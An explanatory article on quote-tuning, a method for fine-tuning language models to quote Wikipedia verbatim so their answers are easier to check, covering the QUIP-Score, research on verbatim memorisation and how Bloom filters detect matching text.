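# Fine-Tuning Language Models to Quote Their Pre-Training Data

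## Checking a model's answer by finding its words in a trusted source

Quote-tuning trains a large language model to give answers that contain more text found word for word in a chosen part of its training data. The aim is to make the answers easier to check, since a program can compare an answer with a trusted collection of text, such as Wikipedia, and mark every stretch that appears there character for character. Five researchers at Johns Hopkins University introduced the method in 2024 because language models sometimes produce false statements, called hallucinations, and readers can't tell from the fluency of the text which sentences to doubt.

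Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, illustrate the method by asking Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, who has won the most Most Valuable Player (MVP) awards in the NBA. Before quote-tuning, the model named LeBron James, then credited Bill Russell and Michael Jordan with five awards each and gave no number for James. After quote-tuning, it named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with a record six awards, which agrees with the Wikipedia paragraph used as the reference answer.

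The two answers also differ in how much of their wording appears in Wikipedia. The QUIP-Score measures this as the percentage of a text's 25-character sequences that a program finds in the trusted corpus. The wrong answer scored 3.9, the right one 60.6, and the reference paragraph 94.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reference paragraph's shortfall from 100 to text processing and possible differences between versions of Wikipedia.

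A quote-tuned answer leaves the reader less to look up. The phrase "won the award a record six times" appears in both the quote-tuned answer and the reference paragraph, and a program can find the match automatically. A reader who trusts Wikipedia can pass over such phrases more quickly and concentrate on the rest, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge still needs checking by hand. The untuned answer has almost no such phrases, so the reader would have to use a search engine to check the record, Russell's eleven championships and Jordan's six.

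The gain in this example, from 3.9 to 60.6, is much larger than average. Over the whole set of test questions it comes from, the untuned model averaged 34.9 and the quote-tuned model 54.5.

### What a model stores and what it produces

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it is trained on an enormous body of text to predict each next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. The Pile, the public collection whose Wikipedia portion serves as the trusted corpus in most of these experiments, holds 825 GiB of documents. The documents themselves are not stored in the model, but it can still reproduce some passages exactly or almost exactly from its weights. This ability is called verbatim memorisation.

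Parametric memory is the broader term for what a model can produce from its weights (also called parameters) alone. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the test for it as whether a model can retrieve facts without an external knowledge base. The quote-tuned Llama-2 met this condition when it answered the NBA question, since only the program that scored the answer had a copy of Wikipedia. Meta has not published Llama-2's training data, but Zhang and colleagues presume that it included Wikipedia because so many developers use Wikipedia. A match therefore shows only that this model's words agree with Wikipedia, though it is reasonable to infer that the model learned them there.

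Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples that changes how an already capable model behaves. Quote-tuning relies on the fact that a model can give many different answers to the same question, rather than on showing the model more Wikipedia. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software draws one of them at random, which researchers call sampling. Running the same prompt again therefore usually produces a different text.

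Zhang and colleagues give two sampled answers to the question of whether *Jeopardy!* or *Wheel of Fortune* is the older television programme. Both correctly pick *Jeopardy!* and give the years 1964 and 1975. The answer that names Merv Griffin as the creator of both programmes scored 31.4, while the one that adds a Roy Leonard as co-creator of *Wheel of Fortune* scored 1.99. The model could already produce the more heavily quoted version, but did not always do so. Quote-tuning uses this variation by sampling 32 answers to each prompt and training the model to favour answers that match more of the trusted corpus.

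The method aims to make verification trivial by "developing models that quote verbatim statements from trusted sources in their pre-training data". A match against the whole of a web-scraped training set would do little to verify an answer, since such a set also contains rumour and error. People therefore have to choose the corpus, and Zhang and colleagues insist that it be of high quality and low risk. They chose Wikipedia, whose text is public and edited by many people.

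There is little direct evidence on whether more matching saves readers time. Zhang and colleagues reason that fewer unmarked stretches leave less to verify, but their experiments count matches and do not time human readers. For evidence about people, they cite *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, which found that people check text faster when the model inserts explicit pointers to fields in a table the user supplies. That finding applies to unmarked quotation from memory only by analogy.

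### Three meanings of "verifiable"

A "verifiable" answer may be one whose words a reader can find in a source, one whose claims the source supports, or one whose claims are true. In everyday quotation all three usually hold, because a careful writer copies a whole sentence, keeps its subject and picks a reliable book. They may not all hold when a language model quotes.

Zhang and colleagues count a string as quoted when the corpus contains a verbatim copy of it. A quote-tuned model writes ordinary prose, and the program finds the copied passages afterwards without relying on quotation marks. A faithful paraphrase adds nothing to the score, and neither does a phrase whose capitals or spacing differ from the original, as Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) note in *According to*, which uses the same score.

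The check also shows only that a phrase occurs somewhere in Wikipedia, not in which article. The matching program, which comes from *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023), tests whether a string occurred in the collection. It stores hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints of pieces of text, and keeps no record of where each piece appeared. Weller and colleagues state this limit explicitly. They claim attribution to a source as a whole and leave attribution to individual documents to other work.

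A matching phrase is not enough to show that a source supports a claim. A source supports a claim if someone who opened it would find that claim there, about the same subject and in the same sense. Twenty-five characters is about five English words, which is often too short to hold a complete claim. The matching phrase in the NBA answer, for example, includes the award and the number six, but not the player. If the model had written that Michael Jordan "won the award a record six times", the phrase would still have matched, but the sentence would have been false.

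Zhang and colleagues give a real example of this kind of gap. When asked how many countries Cadbury sells its products in, the untuned model answered over 150 and scored 44.7. The quote-tuned model answered over 50, which agrees with the Wikipedia reference, and scored 73.8. Tuning therefore helped on the question asked, but the same answer gives Cadbury's owner as the Kraft Foods Group, while the reference gives Mondelez International, "originally Kraft Foods". A reader who took 73.8 as a mark for the whole answer would have had no reason to check the owner.

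A true answer can score low simply because the model used its own words for a fact that Wikipedia also contains, and a false answer can score high. When Zhang and colleagues asked for the maximum data rate of the 802.11a wireless standard, the untuned model replied with one correct sentence, giving 54 megabits per second, and scored only 7.1. The quote-tuned model gave the same figure in a longer answer and scored 32.3.

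An answer can also match its source and still be false, because the source is mistaken or out of date. Weller and colleagues built their test with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, so a sentence about the holder of some office could match that copy perfectly and have been false for years. One of the printed answers also contains an outdated statement. The quote-tuned model correctly dated the premiere of the fourteenth season of *Grey's Anatomy* to September 2017, but then described the season as "currently ongoing". The answer still received a high score of 79.4, though that remark may not have come from Wikipedia.

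Matching still has some value as a sign of truth. Weller and colleagues divided the scale from 0 to 100 into quarters, drew 50 answers from each and checked them by hand for hallucinations. They found hallucinations in ten answers from the lowest quarter (20 per cent) and three from the highest (6 per cent). That is a worthwhile difference, though the samples are small and the questions were ones that Wikipedia can answer. It justifies somewhat more confidence in an answer with a high score, but not skipping the check on a claim that matters. Of the three properties, quote-tuning directly trains for only the first, that the words can be located.

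### How it differs from citation, retrieval and tracing

A citation directs the reader to a document. Retrieval gives the model documents while it writes. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses tracing, which searches for training text that matches the finished output. Quote-tuning changes the model itself so that more of its future output will match training text when someone compares the two. It does not supply documents to the model or references to the reader.

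Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to address weaknesses in the usual methods. A model can cite a page that is irrelevant to the claim, or stray from a document it was given, and in both cases the reader must still read the source and judge. With an exact match, the reader no longer has to make that judgement about the matched words, but must still make it about the rest of the sentence, as the Cadbury answer illustrates.

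Most methods for generating text with supporting evidence bring in external sources when the model answers. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, counts 126 such approaches and 25 that rely on what the model's weights hold. Quote-tuning belongs to the smaller group by the survey's definitions. The quote-tuning paper presents the method as a complement to retrieval and leaves combining the two to future work.

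### From a membership test to a training method

The matching program came first and was built for a different purpose. In March 2023 Marc Marone and Benjamin Van Durme of Johns Hopkins proposed that anyone who releases a large training set should also release a compact record of it, so that outsiders could check whether the set contained a given text. The record was meant for authors who want to know whether a dataset contains their work, scientists who suspect that test questions have leaked into training data, and users who wonder whether a model is plagiarising. Their record of the Pile took up 27 gigabytes, about 3 per cent of the size of the data, and answered queries within milliseconds. One illustration in their paper already suggests that quotation can be desirable. They asked ChatGPT to explain a technical term using text from Wikipedia and highlighted the parts of its reply that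 occur in the Pile.

Two months later Orion Weller, Marone, Van Durme and three colleagues took up that idea, introducing the QUIP-Score and testing according-to prompting, which means adding an instruction to a question, such as to answer only with information attributable to Wikipedia. They found that models could quote more or less when asked to. They published the study at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics, in March 2024.

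A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so somebody has to include it every time. In April 2024 Jingyu Zhang, Marone, Tianjian Li, Van Durme and Daniel Khashabi released the first version of a paper that replaced the instruction with training. Khashabi had also worked on the prompting study. The paper appeared in the proceedings of NAACL, the North American counterpart of EACL, which met in Albuquerque in spring 2025.

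Earlier work treated memorisation mainly as a danger. Researchers used adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model reproduce its training text, to show that private or copyrighted material could leak. Zhang and colleagues asked whether models could use the same capacity to answer ordinary questions with quotations that fit the context and come from a trusted source. This kind of fine-tuning can only increase how often a model quotes text it could already reproduce, so the method depends on how much of the trusted text the model has memorised.

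## What models memorise word for word, and what they cannot repeat

Researchers test for verbatim memorisation by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and comparing what it writes next with the real continuation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) turned this test into a definition that later studies have built on. A passage is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some run of k tokens in the training data and the model produces it exactly when prompted with that run. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is" is "555-6789", the model has memorised the number. The model takes the most probable token at every step instead of drawing one at random, so chance does not affect the result.

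In the prefix test experiments, the continuation had to be right for 50 tokens, which is about 127 characters or 25 words of this training data. The QUIP-Score counts sequences a fifth as long, so a model can fail the prefix test on a passage and still reproduce phrases from it that are long enough to raise its QUIP-Score.

### Size, repetition and the length of the prefix

Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. They gave the models the start of about 500,000 passages from the training data, chosen to include plenty of heavily repeated text, and checked whether the models completed them word for word. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages completed by 19 percentage points. The models rarely reproduced text that occurred only a few times in the training data, but reproduced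 text with hundreds of copies far more often. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages after a prefix of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after one of 450.

A competent model can complete some passages without having memorised them, such as a list of numbers. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent.

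Because the sample over-represents repeated text, these percentages overstate how much of the Pile the models have memorised. Carlini and colleagues estimate that a model with 6 billion parameters memorised at least 1 per cent of the whole Pile.

The prefix test does not reliably show how much a model will quote when asked a question. A question contains far less of the source's wording than the 50 tokens of exact text that produced the 33 per cent figure. On the other hand, the test accepts only one continuation. Carlini and colleagues found considerably more memorised text when they searched the whole training set for the model's output, and that search is closer to how the QUIP-Score works.

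Models also copy training text without being prompted. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that in models of about 1.5 billion parameters, 1 to 5 per cent of the tokens generated without a prompt belong to exact copies at least 50 tokens long. It also reports that removing duplicates from the training data can cut memorisation by up to ten times and improves the model's general performance. Developers therefore have a good reason to remove duplicates, even though their models will then have less memorised text to quote.

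### How often a passage has to occur

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, studied repetition by inserting new passages into the training data of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. From each checkpoint, or partly trained version of a model, they continued training twice, once on the original data and once with a few new passages swapped in at a chosen frequency. The new passages came from web pages published after the Pile's cut-off date, so any difference in how well the two resulting models reproduced them came from the insertions.

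After a passage occurred once in training, a model of 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it, a fragment of a sentence. That result came from training with batches of 128 examples, whereas Pythia's actual pre-training used batches of 1,024. Training adjusts the weights after each batch, so a single passage has less effect in a larger batch. At Pythia's batch size, Huang and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that a smaller model would memorise an arbitrary passage from one occurrence.

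In a sample of training sequences, 94 per cent of those the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised occurred at least once in every five million training examples. The other 6 per cent looked rarer, but Huang and colleagues found explanations for them. Just over half followed a template whose variable part was already in the prompt. About a fifth were variants, in spacing or punctuation for example, of text that a simple string search had undercounted. The rest were predictable patterns, such as ordered numbers, or combinations of frequent patterns. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the passage first appeared in training could already write it out.

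Even in passages that a model has memorised, some tokens come from ordinary prediction. Huang and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal state for a prefix with values from unrelated text, and checked whether the next token changed. Only some of the memorised tokens depended on the prefix, and the model produced the others much as it would produce any fluent text. A quote-tuned model could therefore match Wikipedia either by recalling its sentences or by choosing common phrases that also appear there, and the QUIP-Score does not distinguish between the two.

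Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches of text than earlier ones after the same number of occurrences. A 2.8-billion-parameter model also memorised more after 20 occurrences than a 160-million-parameter one did after 40. In nearly every comparison, ordinary passages were easier to memorise than the same tokens in random order. These results favour quotation from an encyclopaedia, because its prose is regular and other websites copy its articles. They also suggest that stronger models should have memorised more of it.

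### Text that is stored but does not come out

The effect of prefix length shows that a model can hold text without producing it. If a model completes a passage when given a 450-token prefix but not a 50-token one, the passage was in the weights both times. Carlini and colleagues describe such passages as hidden in the model.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured a similar gap for facts. They drew 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each and collected more than four million answers from 13 models. Another language model graded the answers. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original Wikipedia text up to the key name or date, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the statement. In a variant, they replaced the last sentence with a direct question. A fact counted as stored, or "encoded",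 if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either task were right.

Recall was a stricter test. The model received four questions without the surrounding text, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse, and had to answer all four correctly more than half the time. One example is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked where Oasis played their first gig, but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there.

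GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored between 95 and 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of them directly. When the models could write out their reasoning before answering, which Calderon and colleagues call thinking, the failures fell to 11 or 12 per cent. Smaller models stored fewer of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

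The gap between storage and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 84.6 per cent in the first group and 63.3 per cent in the second.

These figures measure knowledge of facts and are much weaker evidence about memory for wording. A model passes the storage test by supplying one name or date, whereas quoting a sentence requires getting every word right. The test also supplies about 100 words of the original, far more help than a user's question gives. The results therefore don't show that GPT-5 can quote 95 per cent of the sentences from which the facts came. Still, the gap between storage and recall gives some reason to think that fine-tuning could help a model quote more without teaching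 it any new text. Calderon and colleagues suggest training after pre-training as a remedy for failures of recall.

Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried such a remedy for facts in *From Storage to Access*. They gave a model a question with an incomplete set of related facts and trained it to write down the missing ones. A second model, which they left unchanged, then tried to answer from the completed set, and the first model was rewarded when the answer was right. Over 80 per cent of the added facts did not follow from the material supplied, and more than half were ones that direct questions had failed to bring out, according to a language model's assessment. After a further stage in which the model learned to answer by itself, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on three sets of multi-step questions was 33.1 per cent, compared with 24.4 per cent before training and 28.0 per cent with ordinary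 reinforcement learning. None of the rewards depended on wording, so the result suggests that training can improve access to facts but does not show whether it can do the same for sentences.

In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) directly compare how well two training methods teach a model exact wording. They trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters on the same biology texts with the same computing budget. The first learned in the usual way, by predicting the next token. For the second, they searched the texts for the contexts most similar to each point in the training data and recorded which tokens came next. They then trained the model to match the distribution of those tokens as well as predict the actual next token.

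Wei and colleagues then ran two tests on both models, using 1,024 training examples each. In the first, the model received the task's context and the first eight tokens of the answer, and had to reproduce the next 16 exactly. The ordinary model did so in 42.4 per cent of cases and the memory model in 49.7 per cent. In the second, the researchers hid a span of four words and checked whether the model's output began with it. The ordinary model succeeded in 22.6 per cent of cases and the memory model in 56.5 per cent, a much larger difference.

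With the same texts and budget, the way a model learned greatly affected how much wording it reproduced from a partial context. But Wei and colleagues trained the two models separately, so the result cannot show whether the second had stored more or could retrieve more of what it had stored. The texts are also formulaic. In one expected continuation, a numbered code "identifies the enzyme's function", which resembles the templates that Huang and colleagues warned about.

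Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning increased verbatim recall of long passages from copyrighted books, in models much larger than the ones used for quote-tuning.

### Passages that leave no exact wording behind

Better access doesn't help when the weights don't store a passage's wording, and they probably don't store it for most rare passages. Carlini and colleagues found that models seldom reproduce text that has only a few copies in the training data, and Huang and colleagues could get no more than a fragment of text that occurred once. The high storage rates for obscure Wikipedia pages don't contradict this, because several pages may give the date of a battle in different words, so the fact can recur often even if no single sentence does. The models with those high rates are also likely to be much larger than Pythia, and larger models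 memorise more, so they may need fewer repetitions of a sentence to memorise it.

Developers can also prevent exact recall. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes Apertus, a pair of openly documented Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both trained with a version of the Goldfish loss. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token. The Goldfish loss leaves out some tokens, so the model does not learn to predict them from the words before them. A fixed rule determines whether to leave out a token based on the 50 tokens before it, so identical copies of a passage have the same gaps.

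The team inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, into the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They then gave the trained models prefixes of 50 to 5,000 tokens from these passages and compared the next 500 tokens they generated with the original text. Their main measure, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Both models scored about 0.18 regardless of the number of occurrences or the prefix length, the same as on Gutenberg passages that were not in the training data.

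How often a passage had occurred made little difference to the larger model's scores. When the model chose the most probable token at each step, its Rouge-L was 0.178 for new passages and 0.188 for those that had occurred 128 times. The longest unbroken match rose only from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent. Choosing tokens this way also made the model repeat itself, which could have lowered the scores artificially, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues reran the test with random sampling. This largely removed the repetition, but the scores remained just as low.

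The exceptions were 22 of the 10,672 Gutenberg passages, which scored 0.7 or more. All of them came from famous texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the United States Constitution. The web pages in the training data contained many more copies of these works, with different line breaks or spacing. A small change in the preceding 50 tokens changes which tokens the loss leaves out, so the model can learn from one copy the words that the loss left out in another. Wikipedia articles also circulate in many slightly different copies, and Apertus may have learned some of their wording in the same way, though the Gutenberg test cannot confirm this.

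A baseline score on 500 tokens doesn't rule out shorter matches either. The training loss omits some tokens but still covers most of each passage, so a five-word phrase may fall between two omitted tokens. Apertus might therefore have memorised some short phrases that quote-tuning could draw out, but presumably far fewer than an ordinarily trained model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the models kept their performance on other tasks, which suggests that a model can lose most of its exact recall and remain useful.

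Pre-training on rephrased text could unintentionally have a similar effect. Good web text is running short, so some developers have a language model rewrite web pages and train a new model on the results. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained a small model to do this rewriting. They rewarded it for improving the text's quality and for keeping its meaning, structure and approximate length, but not for keeping its original words. By their count, the rewritten versions preserved about 95 per cent of the original's key points. Models they trained on equal parts original and rewritten text scored 3.7 to 14.5 per cent higher on a set of 22 tasks than models trained on original text alone.

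Those tasks test reasoning, comprehension and knowledge, not exact recall, so any effect on quotation is an inference. From the rewritten half, the model learns facts in words that may match no trusted source. It also sees the original half fewer times. Yu and Xiong's smaller experiments trained on 28.8 billion tokens, which allows four passes over 7.2 billion tokens of original text, but only two if an equal amount of rewritten text is added. Repetition is one of the main causes of memorisation, so the model should be able to quote less of the original. The effect on Wikipedia's wording depends on how a developer uses the method. Yu and Xiong keep the best original text unchanged and add the rewritten text to it, so a developer who treats Wikipedia the same way could preserve much of its wording.

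### Questions with no quotable answer

For some questions, such as those about events after training, the trusted corpus contains no answer in any wording. A model trained before an election cannot quote a sentence that names the winner. An up-to-date copy of Wikipedia does not help, because the program uses it only to check the answer.

A model can't quote a private document from parametric memory if the document wasn't in its training data. Suppose an employee asks how much notice her contract requires. The model could accurately quote Wikipedia's general text about notice periods without saying anything about her contract. If she pastes the contract into her question, the model can copy the relevant clause, but the words then come from the prompt, not parametric memory. The program would also have to check the answer against the contract, since Wikipedia doesn't contain it.

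Usually only part of a calculation can be quoted. Someone who asks for the monthly repayment on a loan of £187,500 over 23 years at 4.3 per cent can get a formula that matches Wikipedia, but it is very unlikely that any article gives the resulting amount. The borrower needs to check that amount, which means doing the calculation again. The same applies to simple comparisons. In the earlier question about *Jeopardy!* and *Wheel of Fortune*, a model can quote the year each programme began, but it may have to infer which is older.

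Models have the least to quote when they give advice on a new situation. For example, a woman who asks whether her father should move in with her or into a care home may describe his health, her working hours and the size of her flat. A model can quote Wikipedia on care homes, but no article there explains how to weigh these particular facts against one another. A good answer would probably have a low QUIP-Score, and a very high one would suggest that the model had written about care homes in general instead of answering her question.

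## Measuring how much of an answer is quoted

To calculate a QUIP-Score, a program has to look up every 25-character run of an answer in all of Wikipedia. A Bloom filter can do this with far less memory than a table that holds a copy of every run. When Weller and colleagues stored about 100 million runs, a standard Python table took up 11,107 MiB and a Bloom filter took up 163 MiB. They estimated that a table for all of Wikipedia would need about 1.5 terabytes. The Bloom filter is smaller because it stores only a row of bits and no text, but it sometimes reports a match that doesn't exist.

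### How a Bloom filter works

A Bloom filter starts as a row of m bits, all 0. Each of its k hash functions is a fixed calculation that turns any piece of text into a position between 1 and m, so the same text always gives the same positions. Changing one letter of the text gives positions that look unrelated to the original ones.

In *Network Applications of Bloom Filters*, Broder and Mitzenmacher describe how to store an item and how to look one up. Suppose a toy filter has 20 bits and three hash functions. To store the run "won the award a record si" from the NBA answer, a program applies all three functions to it. If they give positions 3, 11 and 17, the program changes those bits to 1. The next run, "on the award a record six", starts one character later and might give positions 6, 11 and 19. Bit 11 is already 1 and stays that way.

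Now suppose someone looks up "won the award a record fi", and the functions give 3, 8 and 17. Bit 8 is still 0. Storing this run would have changed it to 1, so the run can't be in the collection. A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored run, but it can give a false positive, reporting that a run is stored when it isn't. This would happen if a run that was never stored gave 3, 6 and 19, because the two stored runs have already set all three bits to 1.

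Shared bits also make it impossible to delete a run. Changing bit 11 back to 0 to remove one run would also remove the other. If Wikipedia's editors correct an error, the old wording will still match until someone builds a new filter.

The false-positive rate depends on how full the row is. Storing n items means choosing a position kn times, and each choice misses a given bit with probability 1 − 1/m. The chance that the bit is still 0 at the end is therefore about e^(−kn/m). A false positive needs k bits that are all 1, which gives a rate of about

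p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With 10 bits per item and seven hash functions, kn/m is 0.7, so a fraction e^(−0.7), or about 0.497, of the bits are still 0 and about 0.503 are 1. The chance that all seven bits checked for a new item are already 1 is therefore about 0.503^7, or 0.8 per cent. With more hash functions, more bits would have to be 1 by chance, but the row would also fill up faster, and at 10 bits per item seven hash functions give the lowest error rate.

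The formula doesn't include an item's length, so a run of 50 characters takes no more space than one of 25. High accuracy also takes fairly little space. Marone and Van Durme use about 14 bits per item for a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. They calculate that a rate ten times lower would enlarge their 27 GB record of the Pile to about 36 GB, and a rate ten times higher would reduce it to 18 GB.

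### Storing a corpus at intervals

A corpus has almost as many overlapping runs as it has characters. A filter that stored all of them at 14 bits each would be larger than the text itself, since a character of plain English takes up 8 bits. Marone and Van Durme instead cut the corpus into consecutive 50-character pieces and store only those. The filter then takes up 14 bits for every 400 bits of text, or 3.5 per cent, close to the 3 per cent they report.

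Their filter for StarCoder, an open model that writes code, is similar in relative size, at 26 GB for about 800 GB of training data. An extension for a popular code editor uses the filter to highlight any part of the model's output that also occurs in that data. The service runs on one rented machine with 32 GB of memory.

A program that checks a new text has no way to determine where the corpus was cut, so it tests every 50-character run, moving along one character at a time. Marone and Van Durme illustrate this with four-letter pieces. Their corpus contains the string "abcdefghijklmn", which is cut into "bcde", "fghi" and "jklm". A search for the whole string finds these three pieces, each starting four letters after the one before. The program then joins them, a step Marone and Van Durme call chaining, into the single inferred passage "bcdefghijklm", which omits the "a" and "n" at the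 ends.

The search can miss short passages. The string "defg" is in the corpus but produces no match because it lies across a cut. A passage is certain to contain a complete piece only if it is at least 2n − 1 characters long, where n is the length of a piece. This minimum is seven letters in the illustration and 99 characters in the filter for the Pile. With that filter, a copied passage of 150 characters usually produces two matches, and three only if it starts exactly at a cut.

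Chaining can also join pieces that were never together. The string "fghibcde" contains two stored pieces that start four letters apart, so the program would wrongly report that the corpus contains the whole string. Marone and Van Durme think this is very unlikely with long pieces, unless someone deliberately tries to cause it.

Chaining makes false positives easy to spot, because a long chain would require several false matches to occur by chance in exactly the right positions. The researchers tested this by searching the filter for paragraphs from *New York Times* articles published in August 2023, nearly three years after the Pile was created. They found isolated matches but no chains, and the false-positive rate was 0.07 per cent, slightly lower than the rate the filter was designed for. Some of the isolated matches were real, such as one on the name "National Counterintelligence and Security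 Center".

The length of the run mainly determines how often such coincidences occur. In a large part of the Pile, about 1.6 per cent of 50-character runs also occurred elsewhere, compared with 7.5 per cent of 25-character runs and 79 per cent of 10-character runs. The QUIP-Score's 25-character runs are short enough to detect phrases that a model quotes within its own sentences, but they also match more phrases that any writer might use.

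### What the filter behind the QUIP-Score contains

Weller and colleagues built their own filter for Wikipedia and do not state whether it holds every 25-character run or only one in 25. It almost certainly holds every run, because the 1,000 complete Wikipedia pages they scored averaged 99.9 per cent. If it held only one run in 25, a perfect copy of a page would score around 4 per cent. The missing 0.1 comes from a single page that was shorter than 25 characters and so had no runs to match. A filter with one run in 25 also could not produce the averages of 34.9 and 54.5 per cent in the quote-tuning experiments.

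Their memory estimate is for storing "all n-grams", which fits this reading, although its figures are inconsistent. They say the 100 million runs are about 0.07 per cent of those in Wikipedia, but their total of 1.5 terabytes implies a share about ten times larger. If the total is right, the complete Bloom filter takes up about 22 GB.

The figure of 3 per cent therefore doesn't apply to the QUIP-Score. Its filter is probably larger than the text it covers, and is practical because Wikipedia is small compared with most training data. This kind of filter also doesn't hide its contents well. Marone and Van Durme point out that anyone who has a filter that stores every run of characters can rebuild the documents by guessing one character at a time and checking each guess. If the filter stored only spaced pieces, they would have to guess a whole piece at once. This weakness doesn't matter for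 Wikipedia, but a hospital that used its own records as the trusted corpus would need to protect the filter as carefully as the records.

### Calculating the score

For an answer Y and a trusted corpus C, the definition is

QUIP(Y; C) = (number of 25-character runs in Y that occur in C) ÷ (number of 25-character runs in Y)

A text of 120 characters has 96 runs of 25 characters, because the last run starts at character 96. Suppose 90 of the characters form a single span copied from Wikipedia and the rest match nothing. The span contains 66 complete runs, so the score is 66/96, or 69 per cent. If the 90 copied characters instead come in three separate spans of 30, each span contains only six complete runs. The score is then 18/96, or 19 per cent, even though three-quarters of the text is copied in both cases.

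The difference comes from the runs that cross the edge of a span and so mix copied text with the model's own words. A span of s characters contains s − 24 complete runs, so each separate span lowers the count by 24, however long it is. This reduction matters much more for a span of 30 characters than for one of 400. The table shows the effect in a 500-character answer with 400 copied characters.

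| How the 400 copied characters are divided | Matching runs (of 476) | QUIP-Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 span of 400 | 376 | 79% |
| 2 spans of 200 | 352 | 74% |
| 4 spans of 100 | 304 | 64% |
| 8 spans of 50 | 208 | 44% |
| 16 spans of 25 | 16 | 3% |

The score favours a few long quotations over many short ones, but less strongly as the quotations get longer. Zhang and colleagues, who consider long quotations preferable, overstate this limitation when they acknowledge that the score does not distinguish the two. When the amount of copied text stays the same, the score is much higher for spans of 50 characters than for spans of 25, but joining two passages of 200 characters into one of 400 adds only five points. Training on the score therefore rewards a model for extending a fragment into a phrase, but offers little reward for turning two quoted sentences into a continuous passage.

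The score alone doesn't show how long the quotations are. A 500-character answer scores 39.5 per cent whether it contains one quoted span of 212 characters or four separate spans of 71, because both give 188 complete 25-character runs. A reader could check the single span in one place, but might have to look in four places for the others. Reporting the longest match next to the score would distinguish the two answers. Marone and Van Durme already use the longest chain in each text to measure how much of a test set occurs in the Pile.

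Averages over many answers also need care because Weller and colleagues give each answer equal weight. An answer of 40 characters, with just 16 runs, counts as much as one of 1,000 characters. To get enough text to measure, they asked models to explain their answers whenever a question called for only a name or a date.

Even text not meant as quotation usually scores above zero. When Weller and colleagues matched a random sample of 1,000 documents from the Pile against Wikipedia, the average score was 17 per cent. Part of this may come from Wikipedia articles in the sample. About 8 per cent of the Pile's documents are Wikipedia articles, based on counts in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024). If the sample included them, they could account for nearly half of the 17 points. The remainder would be names, stock phrases and passages that other sites share with Wikipedia.

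Weller and colleagues call the score a lower bound on quotation because it misses copied text whose capitalization or spacing has changed, but common phrases can inflate it. False positives from the filter matter much less, since a rate of 0.1 per cent adds at most a tenth of a point.

Still, the score broadly agrees with human judgement. When Weller and colleagues checked their 200 sampled answers for hallucinations, they also judged how much of each was quotation. In the lowest quarter of the scale, 12 per cent of the answers contained no quotation and 76 per cent contained some. In the highest quarter, 52 per cent were entirely or almost entirely quotation, and the other 48 per cent were mostly quotation.

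### Asking a model to quote

Weller and colleagues first used the score to measure the effect of according-to prompting, their method of adding an instruction to a question. They tested it on four question sets: TriviaQA, from trivia websites; Natural Questions, from Google searches; HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia articles; and ELI5, from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models had no access to documents, so they could quote only from parametric memory.

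To rule out the possibility that any extra sentence would raise the score, they also tried instructions that steered the model away from Wikipedia. The table gives ChatGPT's average QUIP-Scores for some of the instructions.

| Instruction added to the question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Use only information attributable to Wikipedia | 37.0 | 30.4 | 28.0 |
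| "Here's a direct quote" from Wikipedia | 33.8 | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| Use no information from Wikipedia | 32.0 | 26.8 | 24.7 |
| Use information from GitHub | 28.2 | 23.2 | 24.3 |
| Use information from Reddit | 26.5 | 22.4 | 21.9 |

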